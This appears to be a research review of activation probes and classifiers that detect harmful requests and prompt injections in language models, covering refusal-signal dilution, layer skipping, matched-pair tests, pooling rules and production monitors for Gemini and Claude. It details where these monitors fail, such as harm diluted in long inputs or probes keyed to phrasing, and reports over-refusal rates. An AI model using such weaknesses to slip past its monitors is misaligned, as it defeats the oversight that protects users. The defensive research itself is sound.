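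DeepAlign, the proposed remedy for this fading, is a form of fine-tuning that acts in the middle of a reply. When the conversation is harmful, it moves the activations away from those of the harmful reply and towards those of a relevant but harmless one. When the conversation is benign, it keeps them close to the original model's. Across several models, this reduced the success of nine kinds of jailbreak to zero or a low level. Wrongful refusals of difficult harmless requests fell by up to 3.5%, and performance on standard tasks dropped by less than 1%. The fading cannot be an unavoidable result of averaging, because fine-tuning did not change the attention mechanism.

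In reasoning models, the refusal signal can also weaken at the end of the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a sharp drop there on harmful prompts and traces it to particular attention heads.

### Harm that is readable but does not decide the outcome

Even a strong signal in the middle layers does not determine what the model does. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) studied models that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. One of them, FlexiDepth, is a version of Llama 3 8B that can skip layers in its upper half. On a set of difficult harmful prompts, the full model gave harmful responses 8.3% of the time and FlexiDepth 41.7%.

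Linear probes on the last token of the input reached an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16, before the skipping begins, so the loss did not come from a failure to represent harm. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 had activations on the harmful side of the probe's boundary at layer 20 and still led to a harmful answer. This extends the earlier distinction between harmfulness and refusal by showing that the link between them depends on particular later layers. The share of such prompts would probably be much lower in an ordinary model, which runs every layer.

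Li and Harris then restored the skipped layers at different stages:

| Layers restored | Harmful responses to difficult harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 12.0% |
| While reading the prompt | 9.6% | 27.6% |
| While writing the answer | 36.4% | 4.8% |
| At both stages | 7.6% | 7.2% |

Most of the safety gain came from the layers that process the prompt, but restoring only those layers also more than doubled over-refusal. The effect depended on which layers ran as well as how many. In a test that restored one layer at a time as the model read the prompt, layer 18 or layer 20 alone cut harmful responses from 50.0% to 21.9%, while layer 32 made no difference.

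A single layer rarely decided the outcome of a particular prompt, though. When Li and Harris skipped one additional layer on prompts the model had refused, it gave a harmful answer in 6 cases and still refused in 170. The refusal of a typical harmful prompt therefore seems to have some redundancy across layers.

Li and Harris also compared a harmless request for help repairing a kind of security weakness with a matching harmful request for help exploiting it. They replaced the harmless request's activation at its last token in layer 16 with the one from the harmful request, and let the model continue. The model began with something like a refusal, saying that it could not provide such material, then went on to explain how to repair the weakness. Replacing the activation with a random one of the same size did not produce the refusal-like opening.

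The transferred activation carried a tendency to refuse but not the subject of the refusal. If the last token had held a full summary of the request, the model should have switched to the harmful task or refused outright. The model evidently still had the original task from the other tokens, which later layers and the tokens of the reply can attend to. This was a single pair of requests, and a larger set might give less clear results.

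Models that run the same layers several times show a similar gap between encoding information and using it. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) compares three such models from the Ouro family. After a single pass, a newly trained linear probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.960 to 0.982. The refusal direction from the full number of passes did worse on the same activations, scoring 0.880, 0.887 and 0.966. In the model that scored 0.966, the direction had settled furthest after one pass, and refusal fell least when the model ran fewer passes. With only three models, this pattern is suggestive at most, but it fits the view that refusal needs the harm signal to lie along the direction that later computation uses, not just to be readable by some probe.

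### Which premises of the mixing argument hold

The best evidence for the averaging premise comes from prompts made of separate requests. In *Safety in Batches*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that when a harmful question shares an input with benign ones, probes still detect the harm at that question. But as the formula predicts, the signal at the end of the input, where researchers usually measure refusal, fades as the benign share grows.

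The effect of harmful text may depend on its share of what the model is about to do, rather than its share of the prompt's text. That could reconcile this result with the finding that one word can outweigh a prompt a hundred times its length. The added word became part of the only request in the prompt, while the separate questions each called for their own answer. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly. A direct test would keep the amounts of harmful and benign text fixed, but make the benign text part of the harmful request in one version and separate from it in the other.

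A last-token probe reads only one vector, but it is doubtful that the model itself relies on a single vector to summarize the prompt. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the strongest refusal signal was at an earlier token, and in Li and Harris's transfer experiment, replacing the last token's activation did not remove the task. When a last-token probe misses a mixed input, the model may still have the information it needs to refuse, and a detector that reads other tokens may find it.

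DeepAlign's effect on long replies suggests that training also affects whether mixtures land on the harmless side. Kim and colleagues trained models to prefer safe responses to inputs with several questions, which greatly reduced the failure. The dilution they measured is therefore a property of models trained for safety mainly on single requests, and developers can change it without replacing the attention mechanism.

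## Probes tested on harmful and harmless requests about the same subject

Reading other tokens helps a detector only if its score tracks harm. A score that tracks the subject of a request, or wording common in harmful requests, will be high for a locksmith's question about opening locks as well as a burglar's, whichever token the probe reads. Matched pairs test for this by keeping the subject the same and changing only whether the request is harmful.

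### Near-perfect separation from 100 examples

The best results for linear probes come from Llorente-Saguer, who studied a base model, a chat model and an "abliterated" model (a chat model whose weights have been edited to remove the refusal direction) from each of four families. The 12 models had 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. For each model, Llorente-Saguer used 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca to fit a direction that ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones as often as possible. The mean AUROC on new prompts was 0.982.

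The directions also separated harmful from harmless requests in datasets not used to fit them. The average AUROC was between 0.961 and 0.979 on harmful requests from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, whether the harmless prompts came from Alpaca or XSTest. Abliterated models scored within 0.003 of the chat models they were made from, which supports Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

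At a false-positive rate of 1%, these directions caught only 79.7% of harmful prompts on average. This is much weaker detection than the AUROC suggests, as was also the case for the plain difference of averages. Reading the last token of the prompt in its chat template caught 90.8% across the four chat models.

Many XSTest prompts use an alarming word in a harmless sense, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. A probe can classify that prompt correctly by detecting that the subject is software, so XSTest does not test the same thing as matched pairs, in which the harmful and harmless requests share a subject.

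### The same subject on both sides

Schwarz applied a similar probe to 450 matched pairs of requests, using five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each one by hand. The two requests in a pair had to share a topic and have a similar form, but one asked for something that would enable harm and the other for legitimate work, such as analysis, moderation or authorised defence. Schwarz used 70 pairs for the main test and the other 380 to check the results.

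The probe takes the largest value of each coordinate across the prompt's tokens and projects the resulting vector onto a difference-in-means direction. Schwarz computed this direction from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, and used another 100 of each to choose the layer and the threshold. The probe and its threshold stayed fixed for every test. The broad test compared other AdvBench prompts with XSTest's harmless prompts.

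| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests flagged, of 70 | Harmless requests flagged, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 | 48 |

The probes caught nearly all the harmful requests, but mostly because they flagged most requests on these subjects, harmful or not. They wrongly flagged between 68.6% and 98.6% of the harmless requests. At the same thresholds, they flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so a developer who relied on XSTest would have missed the problem.

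Length may explain part of this contrast. The requests in the main set have 20 to 38 words, while XSTest prompts are mostly short questions, and a coordinate's largest value tends to rise with the number of tokens. But length is unlikely to explain the fall in AUROC, because both requests in a pair had to meet the same length limits.

The probes were better at comparing two requests on the same subject. The harmful request scored higher than the harmless one in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, depending on the model. A probe can rank pairs correctly even when no single threshold separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose the requests in one pair score 9 (harmful) and 7 (harmless), and those in another score 5 and 3. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold that flags the harmful request at 5 also flags the harmless one at 7, because the subject affects the scores more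 than the harm does.

Schwarz calls this pattern the Entanglement Wall and set criteria for it in advance. The probe's AUROC on broad data must be at least 0.95. On the matched pairs, its AUROC must be more than 0.10 lower, but it must still order more than half of the pairs correctly. Its error on these pairs must exceed 20% even after the threshold is reset using other matched pairs. The original threshold must also cause a substantial problem, such as blocking more than 20% of the harmless requests. For each limit, the whole 95% confidence interval must lie on the required side.

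Three of the five models met every criterion. The two Qwen models gave mixed results because the intervals for their error after resetting the threshold extended down to 17.1%. The other three sets of pairs showed the same pattern, and AUROC fell by 0.165 to 0.344.

### Curved boundaries trained on the same prompts

If the flat boundary were the cause, a curved one trained on the same prompts should do better. Schwarz trained three more classifiers on the same AdvBench and Alpaca activations. Logistic regression also has a flat boundary, but it chooses the weights that best predict the labels instead of subtracting averages. A radial-basis support vector machine scores an activation by its similarity to training examples, so its boundary can curve around clusters. The third was a small neural network (an MLP) with one hidden layer. The table gives the range across the five models, with each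 threshold set by the same rule as before:

| Classifier | Boundary | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | flat | 0.701 to 0.860 | 94% to 100% | 69% to 99% |
| Logistic regression | flat | 0.799 to 0.893 | 43% to 67% | 1% to 7% |
| Radial-basis | curved | 0.726 to 0.803 | 20% to 57% | 1% to 21% |
| Small neural network | curved | 0.778 to 0.876 | 29% to 53% | 0% to 6% |

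The three new classifiers blocked far fewer harmless requests than the difference in means but missed many more harmful ones. None of the thresholds separated the two kinds well. Most requests of both kinds scored above the threshold with the difference in means and below it with the new classifiers.

Logistic regression had the highest AUROC in all five models, so curved boundaries did not improve the ranking. This is less surprising because, with 200 training prompts and several thousand numbers per activation, a hyperplane can already fit the training labels perfectly. A curved boundary cannot fit them any better, and can differ only in how it treats prompts unlike those it was trained on. Schwarz did not test much larger training sets or deeper networks, which might give a different result.

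### Training on the matched pairs themselves

Changing the training data had a much larger effect. In three of the models, Schwarz trained classifiers on four-fifths of the 70 pairs and tested them on the rest, repeating this until every pair had been tested. AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. Logistic regression scored 0.986 to 0.995, and neither curved classifier beat it in any of the three models. Classifiers trained on these 70 pairs also scored 0.930 to 0.982 on two of the other sets.

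The effects of the threshold and the training data can be separated by following the balanced error, which averages the share of harmful requests missed and the share of harmless requests blocked. A detector that blocks everything scores 50%. All the probes below have flat boundaries:

| Probe | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, original threshold | 49% | 50% | 44% |
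| Same probe, threshold reset on matched pairs | 33% | 33% | 23% |
| Logistic regression on broad data, threshold reset | 30% | 19% | 16% |
| Logistic regression on matched pairs | 5% | 4% | 9% |

Resetting the threshold removed about a third to a half of the error, and a better way of fitting the flat boundary removed some more. Most of the rest disappeared with matched training, but that step also changed which activations the probe used. The matched classifiers used activations from the last token of the request, inside the chat template, while the earlier probes pooled over the tokens of the raw text. The training data may therefore account for only part of that last improvement.

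Schwarz also trained a linear probe on about 3,000 requests that were not in the test pairs, from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, and it still did fairly well. The probe again compared the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, but gave less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to harm. On the main set, its AUROC was 0.945 to 0.974, and it scored the harmful request higher in every pair.

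With a threshold set in advance on the other requests, this probe flagged 94% to 97% of harmful requests and 16% to 26% of harmless ones in the main set. On the remaining sets, it flagged 81% to 91% of harmful requests and 5% to 14% of harmless ones. A variant re-estimated the variation around each new request, which gave it a curved boundary, but its AUROC on the main set was no higher. Schwarz selected both methods after seeing that they ranked the matched pairs well, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

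### How much the words alone reveal

High scores after matched training do not prove that a probe detects intent. Schwarz also trained classifiers on the text alone, using counts of words or short character sequences. When trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, these classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.987 on the broad test but only 0.535 to 0.567 on the matched pairs, which is close to chance. A classifier can therefore do well on the broad test without access to a model's activations.

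The same word-based classifiers reached about 0.955 when trained on the matched pairs. The wording must therefore contain clues to the correct label even when the subject is the same, perhaps because a request has to mention its legitimate purpose before a reviewer can label it harmless. The best activation probes scored higher, but in a separate analysis activation-based predictions added nothing measurable to a text classifier's predictions.

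The pairs are also limited because they are synthetic, in English and one turn long, and only one person reviewed them. An OpenAI model classified the requests without seeing their labels and matched 94.2% of them. But it rated the two requests in a pair as having the same form in only 72.1% of its assessments. The sets do not represent ordinary traffic, so the false-blocking rates apply only to requests on these sensitive subjects.

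### Learning the phrasing of a dataset

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes trained on unmatched data learn typical phrasing and alarming words rather than harm. They trained classifiers on last-token activations from seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. These classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the training collections, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the same task.

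The probes could fail almost completely on other datasets. One probe for Llama 3.1 70B, trained to separate ForbiddenQuestions from Alpaca, classified only 0.4% of AdvBench prompts as harmful. This is probably because AdvBench and Alpaca both consist largely of instructions, so the probe could have learned to separate questions from instructions. Llorente-Saguer trained on both harmful and harmless instructions, which may be why those directions transferred much better. The two results also use different measures, and accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold.

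Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these rewrites as harmful, which is good evidence that they respond to phrasing. After GPT-4o rephrased the rewrites, the probes correctly classed 83% to 100% of them as harmless. This is weaker evidence, because a probe that treats all unfamiliar phrasing as harmless would also get the rephrased prompts right, and the AdvBench result suggests that some probes do treat it that way.

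In Gemma 3 4B, every type of classifier that Wang and colleagues tried, including a small neural network, was only about 23% to 30% accurate on the harmless rewrites. The neural network was somewhat more accurate than their standard classifier on the rephrased versions, at 90.2% compared with 82.7%.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes do not use this understanding. But the prompts came from the original collections, which a classifier based on word counts can also separate. The harmless rewrites would have been a better test of what the models understand.

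### Moving a probe to another dataset or model

Probes can detect more than individual words when they are trained on safe and unsafe prompts that are harder to tell apart. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts, which share many alarming words. Each test used a type of prompt absent from training, together with its unsafe counterpart. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931 in four base models, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier.

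Much of this advantage disappeared on OR-Bench, where the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

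Tsatsos mainly wanted to know whether a probe still works after a developer trains the model further. He applied each base model's probe, unchanged, to two models trained from it: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on another model's outputs. The further training rotated the direction from the safe average to the unsafe average by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

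Simple geometry predicts a modest loss. If the safe and unsafe activations form two equally round bell-shaped clouds, and the new direction is at an angle θ to the probe's, then

separation the probe keeps = cos θ × separation available

where separation is the distance between the average scores in standard deviations. A rotation of 30° leaves 87%. In the reasoning models the probes kept 88% to 98%, more than the formula predicted in all four families. Part of the rotation was probably into directions that the probe ignores and in which prompts vary little.

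The transferred probes' decisions were less stable than their rankings. In the reasoning models, they flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts. Larger rotations can harm transfer more. In Gemma 3, Llorente-Saguer found an angle of 73° between the base and chat models' directions. The base model's direction still had an AUROC of 0.922 on the chat model, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 75.1% for the chat model's own direction.

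### Removing a shortcut from the training data

The clearest example of a probe learning a shortcut, and of a way to fix it, involves indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. The input is mixed because the rest of the email is usually benign. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026), the usual test for probes that detect these injections compares moments when an agent has just read one with other moments in the same conversations. The two kinds of moment also differ in their position in the conversation and in how much text the agent has just read.

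A classifier given only seven numbers, four for position and three for length, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test. Standard linear probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a probe has detected an injection.

Kale and Vishwanath built stricter comparisons for six open models. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A look-alike has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They also inserted harmless instructions meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Then they added clean twins and look-alikes to the training data as negatives, together with the rest of the clean conversations and some attacks without special formatting. The table gives medians for new tasks in applications that the probes had seen in training:

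| Linear probe | AUROC, attack against clean twin | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.87 | 80% | 98% | 90% |
| Logistic regression, standard data | 0.92 | 59% | 95% | 81% |
| Logistic regression, matched negatives added | 0.98 | 17% | 11% | 33% |

The last two rows use the same classifier, so the large drop in false alarms between them comes from the training data. The choice of harmless examples also matters. In a separate comparison, adding only clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding an equal number of clean moments from elsewhere in the conversations cut them only to 45%. Adding look-alikes fixed the confusion over formatting but left many twins flagged.

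The benefit was less clear in new applications. False alarms stayed low, at 6% of clean twins and 10% of look-alikes, but the probe caught only 58% of attacks without special formatting, compared with 95% for the standard probe. All its scores were lower in these applications, so some of the reduction in false alarms came from flagging fewer inputs of every kind. It still separated attacks from their clean twins slightly better than the standard probe, with an AUROC of 0.92 versus 0.90. The experiments used a single simulated environment, and nobody tried to design attacks against these probes.

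Together with Schwarz's results, this suggests that much of the gap between broad tests and same-subject tests comes from the training contrasts and the thresholds, not from the flat boundary. Curving the boundary without changing the data helped little or not at all, while better data sharply reduced errors even with a flat boundary. This conclusion applies to harm that shows in what a single request asks for. If harm depends on a combination of features, as in an exclusive-or rule, a linear probe could still fail however well matched its training data are, unless the model has already computed the combination.

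### Asking the model a question first

Another approach is to apply the linear probe to different activations. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) followed each passage with a question to the model, such as whether the passage contained violence, then applied a linear probe to the activation just before the model would answer. If a model can judge harm when asked, as Wang and colleagues found, the question may make that judgement detectable at the token where the probe is applied.

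Tillman and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, tested this on a version of GPT-4o, using passages that experts had labelled for harassment and violence. Probes with the added question needed fewer training examples than ordinary probes and generalised better between English and other languages, and between conversations and other text. With enough training data, probes could also clearly outperform the model's own yes-or-no answers. Adding a question requires more computation, because the model has to process the passage again with the question. Putting the question last reduces the extra computation when there are several questions, because the model can process the passage once and reuse the result.

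Why does the question help? David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, compared different additions to the user's message in three open models. They used 13 collections of prompts and always tested on a collection that the probe had not seen in training. One addition told the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, another told it to classify the input as A or B without explaining the labels, and a third only told it to read the message carefully. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to a probe with no added text:

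| Added instruction | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC, Gemma 4 12B | Detection at 1% false positives, Llama | Detection at 1% false positives, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | −0.4 | +0.6 | −9.1 | +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +2.7 | −8.4 | +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 | +19.6 | +24.2 |

Asking the model to classify the input under the meaningless labels A or B improved the ranking about as much as naming the real categories. The improvement cannot come from alarming words in the instruction, since "A or B" contains none. Not every classification helped. In Llama, classifying the input by grammar raised AUROC by 2.0 points, but classifying it by length lowered AUROC by 1.6. Naming the real categories mattered more at a strict threshold, especially in Llama. The gains were small in the third model, Qwen3.5 9B, where AUROC rose by at most 1.2 points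 and the malicious-or-benign instruction raised detection by 4.5.

In Gemma, the added text also made the harmful-minus-harmless directions for different kinds of attack more similar. David and Fomin computed a separate direction for each collection. The mean cosine similarity between these directions was 0.18 without added text and 0.90 with a classification instruction. With the instruction, a linear probe using a direction computed from all but one collection separated harmful from harmless requests in the remaining one with an AUROC of about 0.93, up from 0.74. Even unrelated text produced most of this improvement, so part of the benefit comes from reading the activation at a later token.

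These tests compared attacks with a general pool of harmless prompts, not with harmless requests on the same subjects. The gain of up to 4 points in AUROC is also small compared with the 14 to 30 point drop Schwarz measured on matched pairs. Adding the classification instruction to those pairs, with the training data and threshold rule unchanged, would show whether the instruction helps a probe distinguish harm from subject.

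## Scoring every token instead of one summary

Better training data helps a probe recognise harm, but it makes little difference if the pooling rule averages fifty harmful tokens with thousands of harmless ones. Models and text filters also often miss harm in such mixed inputs. One remedy is to score every token and pool the scores in a way that preserves a strong signal in one place. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both published designs of this kind in January 2026.

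### Seven pooling rules on one example

Let z_t be a linear probe's score for token t, and let the probe flag the input if the pooled score is above 0. Suppose that harmful tokens score 3 and harmless ones −1, that the harmful tokens form one unbroken passage in the middle of the text, and that the surrounding text does not affect any token's score. The table shows the pooled score for three such inputs:

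| Pooling rule | Formula | 50 harmful tokens in 5,000 | 50 in 50,000 | 3 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | z_n | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | Σ z_t / n | −0.96 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Softmax | Σ a_t z_t, with a_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s) | 0.42 | −0.79 | −0.87 |
| Attention | Σ a_t z_t, with a_t = exp(m_t) / Σ exp(m_s) | 1.40 | −0.48 | −0.67 |
| Maximum | largest z_t | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rolling window | largest z̄_t, the mean score of the 16 tokens ending at t | 3 | 3 | −0.25 |
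| Top-K, with K = 8 | mean of the 8 largest z̄_t | 3 | 3 | −0.25 |

Softmax and attention pooling are weighted averages. Softmax computes its weights from the scores, while attention pooling learns a second score, m_t, for how much each token should count. The example assumes that m_t is 5 points higher for harmful tokens, which gives each of them about 148 times the weight of a harmless one. That is enough in the shorter text, but the longer one has 999 harmless tokens for every harmful one, so the harmless tokens have more total weight.

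The last three rules depend on the highest-scoring stretch of the input, so adding harmless text does not lower their scores. The two window rules miss the three-token passage because each window also contains at least 13 harmless tokens. The last-token rule would often do better in a real model, where attention can carry information from earlier tokens to the last one.

Lowering the threshold to −0.98 would let the mean detect the harmful passage only if every harmless text averaged almost exactly −1. But scores also vary with the subject, and a difference of 0.04 is enough to hide the harmful passage.

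### The cost of taking the maximum

A maximum gives every part of the input a chance to cause a false alarm. If an input has k independent windows, each with a false-alarm rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.001 and k = 500, the chance of flagging a harmless input is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. With 50 windows it is about 5%, and with 5,000 it is more than 99%. To flag only 1% of harmless inputs with 500 windows, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 50,000 per window.

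The windows in a real text overlap and share a subject, so they are not independent. If the 500 windows came in groups of ten that always gave the same result, they would behave like 50 independent windows. The formula therefore tends to overstate the problem, but it explains why a threshold that works for short inputs can fail for long ones.

Averaging within each window reduces false alarms caused by chance. Suppose the scores of harmless tokens vary independently around −1 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 5,000 scores is typically about 2.7, so with a threshold of 0, a maximum over single tokens would flag practically every harmless text of that length. Averages of 16 tokens have a standard deviation of only 0.25, and the highest of them is typically about −0.1, which is below the threshold.

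An exponential moving average does much the same with less memory. It updates a running score e_t at each token:

e_t = α z_t + (1 − α) e_{t−1}

The detector then takes the highest e_t. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used this rule at Anthropic in their 2025 paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They found that linear probes could perform as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation.

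### Very long inputs to Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared pooling rules for probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model since replaced by newer ones. They set the thresholds on short inputs and also trained nearly all the probes on short inputs, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on long inputs made up mostly of computer code. The harmless inputs in this test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

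| Detector | Long harmful inputs missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest exponential average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention pooling | 87.88% | 0% |
| Attention pooling, trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0% | 82.14% |
| Attention within rolling windows, then maximum | 3.03% | 1.23% |
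| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the input | 6.06% | 0.7% |

In Kramár and colleagues' results, attention pooling missed most of the harmful long inputs and flagged none of the harmless ones, as dilution predicts. They write at one point that it raises too many alarms on long inputs, which contradicts these results. For 50 tokens to get half of the weight, their attention scores must exceed those of the other tokens by 4.6 points in a text of 5,000 tokens but by 9.8 points in one of 900,000, and training on short inputs does not require such a large gap. Training on long inputs nearly eliminated the misses, so attention pooling can work at this length if the training data cover it.

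MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, replaces the weighted average with several maximums. A small neural network first transforms each token's activation into a vector y_t. Each of several heads then scores every token along its own direction v_h, and the probe adds up the heads' highest scores:

MultiMax score = Σ_h max_t (v_h · y_t)

Different heads can pick different tokens, so evidence from several places can add up. Harmless text cannot lower the total, but it can raise it, because each head may pick a harmless token that happens to score highly. This is the same problem as in the calculation with 500 windows, and it probably explains why the 20-head version flagged most of the long harmless inputs.

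For further experiments, Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise that takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then the maximum over windows. Its error rates on long inputs were close to those of the attention probe trained on such inputs, although it was trained only on short ones. It did much worse on short harmful requests that another model had rewritten as stories, missing 42.46% of them, compared with 20.65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pooling can preserve a high token score, but it doesn't help when the probe gives none of the harmful tokens a high score.

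The language model also had a slightly lower error across all the tests, 2.04% compared with 2.64% for the chosen probe. This error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. But the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, so Kramár and colleagues combined the two in a cascade. The probe clears inputs that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to the language model.

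The cascade had a lower error than either detector alone when it sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some settings also had a lower error than the language model at about a fiftieth of its cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap for most settings, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Google used these findings when it added probes to Gemini for its users.

### A linear probe on the whole conversation

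The Gemini probes with the lowest overall error are nonlinear even before pooling, because a small network transforms each activation. Anthropic's probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives each token a linear score. It uses activations from every layer of Claude to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its score updates as Claude writes, so it can stop a reply partway through.

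During training, the probe averages its scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one unusually high score is less likely to cause a false alarm. In use, it takes an exponential average instead, which is easier to compute.

The training loss has to deal with a mismatch between labels and predictions. The labels say whether a whole exchange is harmful, but the probe makes a prediction at every token. Two exchanges might begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one turns harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph, because it appears once with each label. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by

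w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ)

where z̄_t is the windowed score and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Suppose a harmful exchange has 90 windows that score −3 and 10 that score 3. The 10 high-scoring windows receive about 98% of the weight, so the probe pays almost no penalty for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange with one window at 3 and 99 at −3, the single high score receives about 80% of the weight, and training pushes it down. This suits a monitor that can interrupt a reply after one false alarm.

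Cunningham and colleagues tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get around Claude's safeguards. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attempts, and using both worked best. The probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more benign scientific requests. The inputs were at most 20,000 tokens long, so this was a much milder test of dilution than the one for Gemini.

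The full system is a cascade. The probe sends suspicious exchanges to the Haiku classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines the outcome. For a month starting in December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. Since nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, the system's false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%.

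The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier one that ran a single large classifier on every exchange. The earlier system flagged slightly less traffic, 0.038%, so the new one was more efficient and robust but did not reduce false alarms. In about 198,000 attempts to break the new system, testers found one serious weakness, the lowest rate among the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared.

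### When a few alarming words dominate

Pooling rules that favour the highest scores can make a probe rely on a few alarming words that experts also use in legitimate work, and more smoothing may not fix this. Anthropic's training data already included many harmless technical conversations, but false alarms persisted. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) attributes them partly to the pooling rule, which lets a few tokens decide the outcome.

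Their remedy has two parts. The first is top-K pooling during training, with windows of 16 tokens and K = 8, so that several windows have to support a harmful verdict. The second is a penalty on uneven scores in harmless exchanges:

penalty = Σ p_t (z̄_t − μ)² / Σ p_t

Here p_t is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the window's score, and μ is the weighted average score. The penalty is zero if all the windows score the same and grows if a few score far above the rest. He et al. apply it only to harmless exchanges because the evidence in a harmful one may legitimately be concentrated in a few places. Applying it to both kinds generally made detection worse.

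They tested linear probes on three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they report a 35.55% gain in the true-positive rate over strong streaming baselines, meaning other probes that score text as it arrives. This gain is probably in percentage points rather than a proportional increase. They also report a 16.80% gain in AUROC restricted to false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. That is the difference between 65.35% for Anthropic's method and 82.15% for theirs, on biology conversations with Llama 3.1 8B.

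Most of that improvement came from top-K pooling, which raised the score to 78.83% without the penalty. The gain was much smaller on chemistry, where the two parts together raised the score from 78.93% to 81.68%. The gain was smaller still on a general collection of high-stakes conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the weapons-related conversations.

Top-K pooling is less strict than its description suggests. He and colleagues end a window at every token, so each token belongs to as many as 16 windows. One extreme token can therefore fill all eight top places, which gives the same score as taking the maximum over windows. Some of the gain may instead come from another change in the training, which replaced a separate loss at each token with a single loss for the whole exchange.

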